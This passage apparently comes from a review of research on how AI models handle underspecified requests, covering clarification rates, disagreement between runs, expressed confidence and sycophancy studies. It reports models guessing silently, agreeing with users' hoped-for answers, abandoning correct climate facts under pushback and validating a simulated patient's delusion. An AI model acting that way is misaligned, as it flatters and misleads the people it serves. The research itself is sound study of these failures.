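| GPT-5.6-Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
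| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked about 16 times as often in NullClaw as in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6-Sol asked about twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw, so the effect of a harness depends on the model. Huang and colleagues found that asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, but almost all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw. The other three harnesses averaged 8.5–10.7%, and when they left NullClaw out, rates varied more between models than between harnesses.

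It is unclear why NullClaw differs. Its agents also asked more often when the task had no gaps, by about six percentage points, so part of the effect is unrelated to gaps. They worked under tighter limits on what they could do, and the experiment counted requests for permission as requests for clarification, so some of the extra questions may have been about permissions. No request in the experiment received a reply.

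Developers have a reason to limit how often their harnesses ask questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts (a figure Ji and colleagues also cite), and it introduced a more autonomous mode because users were growing tired of the prompts. A permission prompt only requires a yes or no, unlike a question about what the user wants, but people who have stopped reading the prompts may not read the questions carefully either.

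### Telling a model to ask

If models guess only because nobody invites them to ask, an explicit invitation should stop the guessing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The models worked on office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, with information removed from each task. The prompt warned the models that the task might lack critical information, told them to use the tool to get any missing details, and said that an automatic grader would look for exact answers.

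| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | (none) |

Models didn't need to ask a question in every session, because they could work out some of the missing details. Even so, these rates are low for models that had just been told to ask. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is an odd label for a model that asked in about half of the sessions when every task had something missing. The label fits better if it means that GPT-5.2 asked questions that didn't help, since it succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the models may differ for reasons unrelated to their questions.

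The 0% for Gemini 3 Flash is less general than it looks. Each model's 100 sessions covered only seven underlying tasks, with randomness in the output switched off, so many sessions were probably near-repeats. The tasks were also hard, and a model struggling to operate the software may be less likely to ask about a missing detail.

Results from Pu and colleagues suggest that the same model does ask in other settings. Their tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of work with external tools, and had one or two details missing. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first without a tool for asking a simulated user questions and then with one.

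| Model | One detail missing | Two details missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 → 73.7 | 38.7 → 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 → 76.3 | 35.5 → 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 → 68.4 | 40.3 → 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 → 71.1 | 43.5 → 72.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 → 63.2 | 38.7 → 66.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained 27 points when two details were missing, which is hard to explain unless it used the tool. All five models gained, and with two details missing, most recovered more than half of what they had lost. Gains would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Pu and colleagues chose half of the MCP-Atlas variants from cases where agents had consistently failed without the missing information. Still, the table shows that current models can ask useful questions and that several ask them often enough to change the result.

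Gulati and colleagues did not run their sessions without the instruction, so it is unclear how often GPT-5.2 would have asked anyway. They did show that an instruction and a tool do not guarantee a question. A team that relies on a line such as "ask if anything is unclear" should check its logs to see whether the model actually asks.

### What the questions were worth

A question helps only if the agent asks it about the right task and early enough. Huang and colleagues estimated how much success would have improved if every request for clarification had received a complete answer. For a run on an incomplete task, let *C* be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, and let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. *F* is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated success of the run is

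(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

To estimate the effect of perfect answers, the formula replaces the result of each run in which the agent asked with the success rate on the complete task. Runs without a question keep their actual result. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs, compared with 76.5% when the instructions were complete. Perfect answers would have raised the success rate to an estimated 36.6%, closing less than half of the difference, because agents asked no question in most of the runs that needed one. Among the failures that complete information should have fixed, agents asked in 37.0% when the goal was missing and in 4.2% to 16.5% for the other kinds of missing information.

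The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing, including things the agent did not ask about, and it leaves out any damage the agent did before asking. In practice, a single answer might help much less.

When a model asks also matters, at least for some tasks. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues removed the question tool and gave agents the missing information at fixed points during their work. Of 18 combinations of model and MCP-Atlas task with an unclear goal, 40% were solved at least once in three attempts without the information, compared with 78% when it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 44% at the halfway point. Information that arrived later made no difference. Learning about a missing data source early mattered less, presumably because agents could find some sources by exploring. GPT-5.2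 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically asked their questions around the halfway point, which by this measure is far too late for questions about goals.

The other two benchmarks in the study do not show such a sharp decline. In SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, information about the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even when it arrived nine tenths of the way through. In TheAgentCompany, the benchmark used to measure when models ask, goal information made no clear difference at any point. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that late clarification is worse than none for every type of missing information. It is safer to conclude that asking early is usually better, and that how quickly a question loses value depends on the kind of work.

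### How general the habit is

Models from all six families in these experiments (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM) often proceed without asking a question. GPT-5.2 had the highest average rate of asking across a whole set of incomplete tasks, at 52%, with an explicit instruction to ask. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer model, asked in 10–19% of runs without such an instruction, depending on the harness. The two experiments used different tasks, so they can't show whether newer GPT models ask less, but they give no sign that the habit of guessing is disappearing.

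The rates vary too much for asking to be a fixed trait. Su and Cardie's 5% for chat questions is a poor guide to what an agent will do, since Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of its DevOps runs. The difference between harnesses and the gains Pu and colleagues found with a question tool suggest that asking depends partly on product design. But models also took little account of potential damage, and some seldom or never asked even after the prompt told them to, which fits a trained habit better.

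Although the models tend to proceed without asking, the families differ in how often they ask under the same conditions. In NullClaw, the DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 asked in about a third to a half of runs, while both GPT models stayed near 10%. These rates don't show whether two models that proceed will choose the same reading. But because models often proceed without asking, a user can't treat the absence of a question as a sign that the specification was complete.

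## Whether a guess shows any sign of doubt

A model that doesn't ask a question might still give the user some warning. Repeated runs might produce different programs, the model might state a low probability when asked how sure it is, or its reply might contain words such as "probably". For code, researchers have mostly relied on differences between runs.

### Disagreement as a warning

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model given the same description twice can write two different programs. If the description has one sensible reading, the programs should vary in style but behave alike. If it has several, some programs should follow one reading and some another. A tool could then find gaps in the description by comparing how one model's programs behave, without being told what the right program is.

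Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built such a tool. It works in six steps:

1. The model writes some test inputs for the task, and the tool makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the same description.
3. The tool runs every program on the test inputs and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
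4. If there is only one group, the tool treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.
5. If there are several groups, the model receives one program from each, works out what in the description could explain the differences, and writes clarifying questions.
6. The tool adds the user's answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

With GPT-4, the tool flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. After ten people answered the questions, the share of all tasks with a passing program rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because the participants could see the benchmark's tests while they answered. The tool generated no questions for the other 287 tasks, and the method gives no way to count how many of those also had gaps.

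### Ten runs, one wrong program

Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used the ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of MBPP tasks that Larbi and colleagues had introduced, as well as underspecified versions of HumanEval and of 182 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition tasks.

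Let supp(*d*) be the set of different behaviours among the programs that a model writes for a description *d*. Semantic collapse means that this set has a single member:

|supp(*d*)| = 1

The collapse is benign if that one behaviour is the intended one, *P\**, and detrimental otherwise. A user who doesn't know *P\** can't tell which has happened, because all the runs agree in both cases.

To test for collapse, Richter and Papadakis drew programs one at a time and ran each on the benchmark's own test inputs. They stopped as soon as a program behaved differently from the first, since one exception rules out collapse. If all *k* programs matched (*k* was normally 10), they counted the task as collapsed.

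The gaps increased disagreement on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they made two programs for the same task 2.8 times as likely to differ on a random test input as with the original descriptions. But for 50.3–73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of gap, all ten runs produced the same behaviour. Detrimental collapse affected 10–16% of the original MBPP tasks and 23–55% of the underspecified ones.

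Qwen3-32B's figures need caution. Its rate on ambiguous tasks fell from 73.0% at ten runs to 23.8% at 25, but if the runs were independent, it could not have fallen much below 43%. Its pass rates on incomplete tasks are also identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at every number of runs, which may be a copying error. Without Qwen3-32B, the range at ten runs is 50.3–66.1%, so the main finding doesn't depend on it.

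Agreement between runs does carry some information. The published rates for GPT-4.1-mini imply roughly the following, all in percent:

| Underspecified tasks | All ten runs behaved alike | Wrong when all runs behaved alike | Wrong when runs differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50 | 46 | 82 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56 | 58 | 80 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57 | 87 | 91 |
| HumanEval | 76 | 14 | 74 |
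| LiveCodeBench | 53 | 60 | 92 |

Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but agreement is only weak evidence that a result is correct. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, almost half of the unanimous results were wrong. The contradictory tasks are weaker evidence about the models, because the tests accept only one way of resolving each contradiction.

A model can show detrimental collapse without having misread anything. On LiveCodeBench, 18–32% of tasks showed it before any gaps were added, probably in large part because the problems are hard and a model can fail a hard problem in the same way every time. Adding gaps left that rate the same or slightly lower. The LiveCodeBench descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which supply some of what the wording leaves out. HumanEval descriptions also include examples, and adding gaps there multiplied the rate of detrimental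 collapse by 1.07 to 3.67. The clearest evidence therefore comes from MBPP, whose descriptions are very short.

The MBPP gaps are artificial, however, and the tasks are small Python functions. Gaps that a researcher adds on purpose may differ from those left by a person who forgets to mention something, although the mixed-list task shows that collapse also happens at a gap nobody planned. Richter and Papadakis found that each model was often consistent with itself, but they did not check whether the three models collapsed onto the same wrong program.

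### How many runs would be enough

Ten matching programs might simply be too few. Suppose that a model follows some other reading with a total probability of *ε* in each run. The chance that *k* independent runs all miss those readings is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. To keep that chance at or below *δ*, the number of runs must be at least

*k* = log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*), rounded up

With *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, the formula gives 298.07, so it takes 299 runs to be 95% sure that all other readings together have a probability below 1%. Richter and Papadakis round this to 300. The table applies the same formula to smaller numbers of runs and adds their estimates of the cost of running all 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

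| Matching runs | Probability that other readings could still have | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | up to 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | up to 11% | $32.60 |
| 300 | up to 1% | about $391 |

So after ten matching programs, the model might still choose a different reading in one run out of four. More runs help, but slowly. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse fell from 11.1% at ten runs to 8.5% at 25. A higher temperature setting makes a model's output more random and needs no extra runs. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the rate from 15.1% to 10.3%.

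The runs also have to include an input that exposes the difference, such as a mixed list whose largest number is a float. In practice a tool must generate its own inputs. With 1,000 generated inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates of detrimental collapse were mostly 3–14% higher than with the benchmark's inputs, but on LiveCodeBench the rate roughly halved. Richter and Papadakis attribute this drop to generated inputs that match the model's own understanding of the task.

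If a model wrote three hundred identical programs from the same description, that would be good evidence that it nearly always interprets the description in one way. But the description could still have other readings, and its author may have meant one of them.

### Questions built from the model's own guesses

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini followed ClarifyGPT's procedure. A language model that knew the intended program played the user. Whenever the sampled programs behaved differently, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question, received an answer and tried again. The conversation ended when all the programs behaved alike. The table gives the results as percentages of tasks.

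| Underspecified tasks | Passed without questions | Passed after the conversation | Passed with the original description | Wrong, with no question asked | Wrong, despite questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 32.3 | 16.4 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 49.7 | 36.5 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.0 | 6.1 |
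| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 41.7 |

The procedure helped most where the runs tended to disagree about the point that mattered. It recovered nearly all of the lost performance on HumanEval, but less than half on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, even though the simulated user could answer any question. In 23.0% of those MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the same wrong program every time and therefore asked no questions.

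In another 25.7%, it did ask, and the program was still wrong. Richter and Papadakis explain that the model can only ask about differences among the programs it wrote. Suppose that every program for the mixed list counts floats, but some return nothing for an empty list and others raise an error. The model will ask about empty lists. Once the user has answered, all the programs agree, so the model never asks whether floats should count.

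The conversations stop only when the programs agree, so every task that is still wrong at that point counts as a detrimental collapse. Detrimental collapse on the ambiguous tasks therefore rose from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7% at the end, even though the pass rate also rose. But the user loses the disagreement that had marked some of the tasks that are still wrong as doubtful.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit in general terms by separating world ambiguity, the number of valid answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model with information about only the later film gives the same answer however often it runs, so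 a tool that compares its answers finds no ambiguity. The model could still generate a question about which version the user means if it had information that an earlier film existed but not who was in it. The paper's measure covers only readings that a model can answer, so it excludes such cases.

The tests covered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving them all.

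The other reading of the mixed list doesn't appear in the runs, but missing knowledge is probably not the main problem, since a model that can write a function for the largest number can also write one for the largest integer if asked. Tang and colleagues also found signs that models can give answers that repeated runs miss. On 100 carefully checked questions, they compared asking each model 50 separate times with asking it once to list every plausible answer. They scored each method from 0 to 100, with deductions for invented answers and for missing answers that the model gave reliably once the question specified the reading. GPT-5.5 scored 61.8 with 50 runs and 68.5 with one list, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 55.5 and 59.4. The two Qwen models did better with repeated runs.

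The two GPT models also did better with a list than with repeated runs on 96 ambiguous requests that they had to turn into database queries. GPT-5.4-mini scored 36.1 with 50 runs and 53.3 with a list, while GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 and 52.0. For the newer GPT models, asking for the possible readings may therefore be cheaper and more informative than running the same request again. But at these scores, the models still omit some readings from their lists and invent others.

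### What models say about their own certainty

A user can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps with ambiguous questions. They took 539 clear questions and removed a key detail from each to make an ambiguous version. After a model answered, they showed it the question and its answer again and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

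Their score measures how well these probabilities sort good replies from bad ones. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and a score of 0 means sorting no better than chance. A direct answer to an ambiguous question always counts as bad, because the model should have asked a question instead.

| Model | Clear questions only | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.305 |
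| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.764 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.572 | 0.528 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.437 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.333 |

GPT-4.1 had the best score on clear questions and the worst on the mixture. It answered 94.8% of the clear questions correctly and never asked for clarification, so about 95% of its bad replies in the mixture were answers to ambiguous questions. Its mixture score therefore mostly reflects whether it stated lower probabilities for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. The score of 0.305 suggests that it did so somewhat, but not dependably. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-14B did this better.

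Agreement between runs also became less useful in this experiment. When Goloburda and colleagues added the ambiguous questions, the average score for a simple consistency measure across the five models fell from 0.511 to 0.358. None of the five is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and only GPT-4.1 comes from a closed developer, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

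Most users never ask for a probability and see only the wording of the reply. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the doubt that models express unprompted. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model received every question once in full and once without naming the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

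The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases, far more often than in Su and Cardie's experiment, perhaps because "this chief" makes it so obvious that something is missing. When the models did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

Their wording gave little warning of this. When the question was incomplete, 27.3% of wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correct answers contained a hedge more often when the question was incomplete (16.4% compared with 8.2%). Overall, about 22% of answers to incomplete questions had a hedge, compared with about 14% of answers to complete ones. The models sounded slightly less sure when the question was incomplete, but the extra hedges did little to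 separate wrong answers from right ones.

Sadi and colleagues also counted how often an answer named the person or thing it assumed, or noted that something was missing. Only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) did either. This is a more direct measure of silent assumptions than Su and Cardie's labels. The count is approximate because it came from a text search, which can miss unusual phrasings. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have made the models less likely to state their assumptions.

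Some models may represent more ambiguity internally than their answers show. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, 2026) compared the internal activity of open-weight models on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of them. They calculated the average difference and added it to the models' activity while the models judged whether sentences were ambiguous. This made the models more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, but it was larger for sentences that really were ambiguous. They then used these differences to guide further training, which brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't give their users.

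## Whether the guesses lean towards what the user seems to want

Suppose a manager asks a model whether sales rose after her company redesigned its website, but doesn't say what to compare them with. Sales were 4% higher than in the month before the redesign, but 3% lower than in the same month a year earlier. If the model always compares with the month before, whatever the user seems to want, its guess isn't sycophantic, even if the manager likes the answer.

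The guess becomes agreeable only if it changes with what she seems to hope for. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model compares with the month before when the manager has said she hopes the redesign worked. Let *p*₂ be the same probability when she has said she always thought the redesign was a mistake. Then

lean = *p*₁ − *p*₂

If both probabilities are 0.9, the lean is zero and the model is just guessing what is likely. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, the lean is 0.5 and the answer depends on the manager's mood about half the time. Researchers have to keep the gap fixed and change the hint to measure the lean, but most research on sycophancy measures something else.

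### What studies of sycophancy measure

| What the model does | Example | Bearing on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to pushback | It answers correctly, the user objects, and it changes its answer | Weak, because the question had one right answer and the model had already given it |
| Endorses the user's conduct | The user describes a quarrel and the model takes the user's side | Partial, because the model has heard only one side and has to suppose the rest |
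| Accepts a premise | The user asks for a proof of a false theorem and the model writes one | Closest, because the request treats an open or false point as settled |

Accepting a premise often looks like ordinary helpfulness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) gives the example of a user who writes "I think X. What should I do?" A model that offers suggestions without questioning X has implicitly affirmed it. Similarly, the user in the earlier payment example asked for a module to retry timed-out payments, which presupposes that those payments failed. An agent that just writes the module accepts that premise.

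### Taking the user's side

The largest study of endorsement is the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in the journal *Science*. They tested 11 models. According to Computertrends' *AI modely pořád lichotí uživatelům a snižují jejich ochotu řešit konflikty*, the closed ones were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other seven were open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. For each model, a judge model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

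endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action / replies that clearly affirm or reject it

They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so "48% more";
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, where the models sided with the poster 51% of the time;
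- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying about when the user sent some documents, where the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The Decoder describes a Reddit post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

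Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as models endorsing users 49% more often than humans do. The figure is probably a difference in percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts. If so, the effect is larger than a 49% relative increase. But the rates exclude replies that took no clear side. For the median model, they cover only 885 replies to the advice requests (about 29%) and 1,432 to the harmful statements (about 22%). The human rate on the Reddit posts is also zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned, though they checked that the result held with other human judges.

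The models differed a good deal in how agreeable they were. Geekweek's *AI mówi ludziom to, co chcą usłyszeć. Zbadali jej pochlebstwa*, citing the preprint, reports that DeepSeek was among the most agreeable on all three collections, while Gemini and a small Mistral model were consistently among the least.

The implications of this for gaps are less clear. A one-sided account of a quarrel leaves a lot open, and a model that endorses the narrator has in effect filled in the other person's side in the narrator's favour. But the narrator was always the person asking for advice, so the study can't distinguish a model that tries to please the user from one that believes what it reads. Having the other party describe the same quarrel would distinguish them, because a sycophantic model would side with each party in turn.

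### Why users may not object

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the model to endorse users about as often as commercial products do, and another to disagree with them.

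| Effect of the agreeable replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Developers who train on users' ratings would reward agreeable replies.

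The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Similarly, if a model silently accepts a doubtful premise in a request, the user may well conclude that the model has checked the premise and agrees with it.

### Stating an opinion or asking a question

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, come closer to varying only the hint. The group, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into statements of five forms: a plain assertion, one beginning "I believe", one beginning "I am convinced", and two attributing the same belief or conviction to "the user". Each form had a positive and a negative version. With the original questions, this made 440 prompts, which GPT-4o, GPT-5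 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered ten times.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a possible total of 15. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions. Scores were low overall, with a median of 1 and a highest score of 11.

Part of this difference comes from the measure itself. A plain question contains no opinion to agree with, so replies to it will nearly always score close to zero. The differences among the statements are better evidence, because the claim stayed the same and only the user's apparent investment in it changed. Replies to "I believe" scored well above replies to a plain assertion, and "I am convinced" scored slightly higher still. Replies also scored higher when the belief was "mine" than when it was "the user's".

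The group then tried several ways to reduce the effect. The table gives their statistical estimates, which have no natural unit. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The prompt told the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate step rewrote it, and the model saw only the question | −0.55 |

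The last method worked best, presumably because the model's input contained no opinion to follow. A user can get much the same benefit by asking "why are these payments timing out?" before asking for a retry module.

This still doesn't measure whether the guesses lean towards what the user seems to want, because the total score combines agreement with flattery, and a model that gave the same answer more warmly could score higher. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports a small test of ChatGPT in which the shift was slight. When the reporter said that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT began by agreeing "with part of that". When the reporter claimed the opposite in a new chat, it began "Broadly, yes". Both replies went on to add qualifications.

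### Giving way under pushback

Models' answers shift much more when a user argues. University College London tested 15 models for UNESCO and presented the results at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, the models answered about 90% of straightforward climate questions correctly. When users repeatedly disputed the correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and every model eventually endorsed some false claims.

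The most widely quoted result is less clear, because news outlets report it differently. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report as finding that models "pivoted" eight times out of ten at the first mild disagreement. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* says that eight in ten models changed their responses. IBTimes UK reports more narrowly that, of the answers that changed, eight in ten did so at the first objection. This narrower version fits the other figures best. If models had abandoned eight in ten of all their correct answers, accuracy would have dropped from 90% to about 18%. It fell by 31 to 35 points, which suggests that they gave up somewhat more than a third.

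A reporter tried this on ChatGPT for TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change* and got a different result. ChatGPT said "You're partly right" and later apologised for being too defensive, but largely stuck to the scientific consensus. One conversation can't outweigh a test of 15 models, but it shows that a model can sound as if it is giving in without changing its answer.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* (Iyer, 2025) describes SycEval, a study that found sycophancy in 58% of interactions with older GPT, Claude and Gemini models. That total includes cases where the user was right and the model switched to the correct answer. Objections with citations were the most likely to move models to a wrong answer. A model that can't check a citation has some reason to take it seriously, so these cases look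 more like misplaced trust in evidence than a tendency to please the user.

With specifications, pushback from the user matters mainly after the model has raised a concern. For example, an agent may correctly warn that a timed-out payment has probably gone through, then write the retry module anyway because the user replied "I don't think so".

### The same tendency in several families

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published their findings in parallel. Anthropic's findings are in Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They used a version of Claude Opus 4 to play users in long, unusual conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A Claude model then scored the results.

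Their summary lists sycophancy as a problem for every model except OpenAI's o3, but their detailed findings describe familiar forms of it in all the models, including o3. In one conversation, under instructions to emphasise empathy, o3 repeatedly validated a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that her oncologist was poisoning her. The most extreme cases were especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which usually pushed back at first but became encouraging after the user had ignored their advice for several turns.

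Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend on which situations the simulated users explored. The newer comparisons suggest that sycophancy is widespread but varies in degree between models. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o clearly more sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 the least sycophantic of the three. All 15 models in the UNESCO test eventually gave way, though a single lapse was enough to count.

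Two models from different families could fill a gap in the same way if both tend to please the user, because both would be following the same hint. The comparisons above don't test this, since they measure how agreeable each model was, not which reading it chose.

### False premises and orders to answer

Petrov and colleagues tested models directly on false premises in *BrokenMath*, a benchmark from October 2025. Garattoni, in *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes*, reports that they planted small errors in 504 mathematical problems to see whether models would notice. GPT-5 went along with the error in 29% of cases and DeepSeek 3.1 in 70%, the best and worst results among the models tested. *It agrees because you pushed back* says there were ten models.

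These models worked from a demonstrably false premise, and many invented steps to support it, much as a coding agent does when it builds on a mistaken diagnosis. But a model can also miss a planted error because the mathematics is hard. To show that it was deferring to the user, researchers would need to ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the statement is true. Deference is clear only when the model answers "no" in that conversation but still supplies a proof in the original one.

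An experiment posted to an online forum in 2026 tested 11 models on 291 multiple-choice tasks, some of which were unanswerable or too ambiguous to answer, and then repeated the tasks with an order to answer every question and never claim insufficient information. Compared with a harmless message about a quality audit, this order lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 26.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 15.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only two or three points, which could be chance. When the order came with a threat to the model's survival, however, both Claude models did worse on the tasks that called for a clarifying question, though there were only 33 of these.

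The models could recognise many of these gaps but guessed anyway because the prompt told them to. This is good evidence that an instruction can stop a model from objecting, and system prompts for customer service often contain a similar instruction. It is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because the prompt explicitly forbade the reply that was scored as correct. The prompt also didn't indicate which answer the user wanted, so the results can't show whether guesses lean towards that answer.

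### Changing only the user

The campaign group Global Witness ran a test much closer to the one the definition of lean calls for. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), its investigators posed as two users, whose opening messages The Nerve prints. "Harry Smith" disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred to get his information from online influencers. "April Peters" liked scientists and believed that Covid-19 was real. The investigators then compared what chatbots told each persona about climate change.

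A user who asks whom to follow on climate usually doesn't say what makes a source good, so the model has to guess. Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation* (2025) compares the recommendations given to two users, one of them a climate sceptic. ChatGPT's guess leaned towards what the sceptical user seemed to want, as it recommended climate sceptics or denialists, with a warning. Meta AI's guess hardly leaned, as it made similar recommendations to both users, including climate activists and official bodies.

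This demonstration used only two invented users, so it gives no reliable rate. The hint was also unusually strong. Harry had never mentioned the climate, but he had said where he liked to get his information, so a chatbot that recommended influencers was partly doing what he asked.

### Pleasing the user or understanding the user

Someone who regards gap-filling as competent inference will object that following a hint is exactly what a good listener does. If a gap has two readings, A and B, the right response to a hint is

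odds of A after the hint = odds of A before × P(hint | A) / P(hint | B)

The last term is how much more often people give that hint when they mean A than when they mean B. Suppose the manager's two comparisons start out equally likely, and she mentions that the figure is for a monthly report. If people who want the month-before comparison say this three times as often as people who want the other one, the odds become 3 to 1, and a large lean towards the month-before comparison would be justified. The model should choose it 75% of the time if it matches its choices to the odds, or always if it picks the more likely reading.

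By contrast, people say "I hope the redesign worked" about equally often whichever comparison they have in mind, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. A model that switches comparisons after reading it has wrongly treated the user's hope as evidence about which comparison the user meant.

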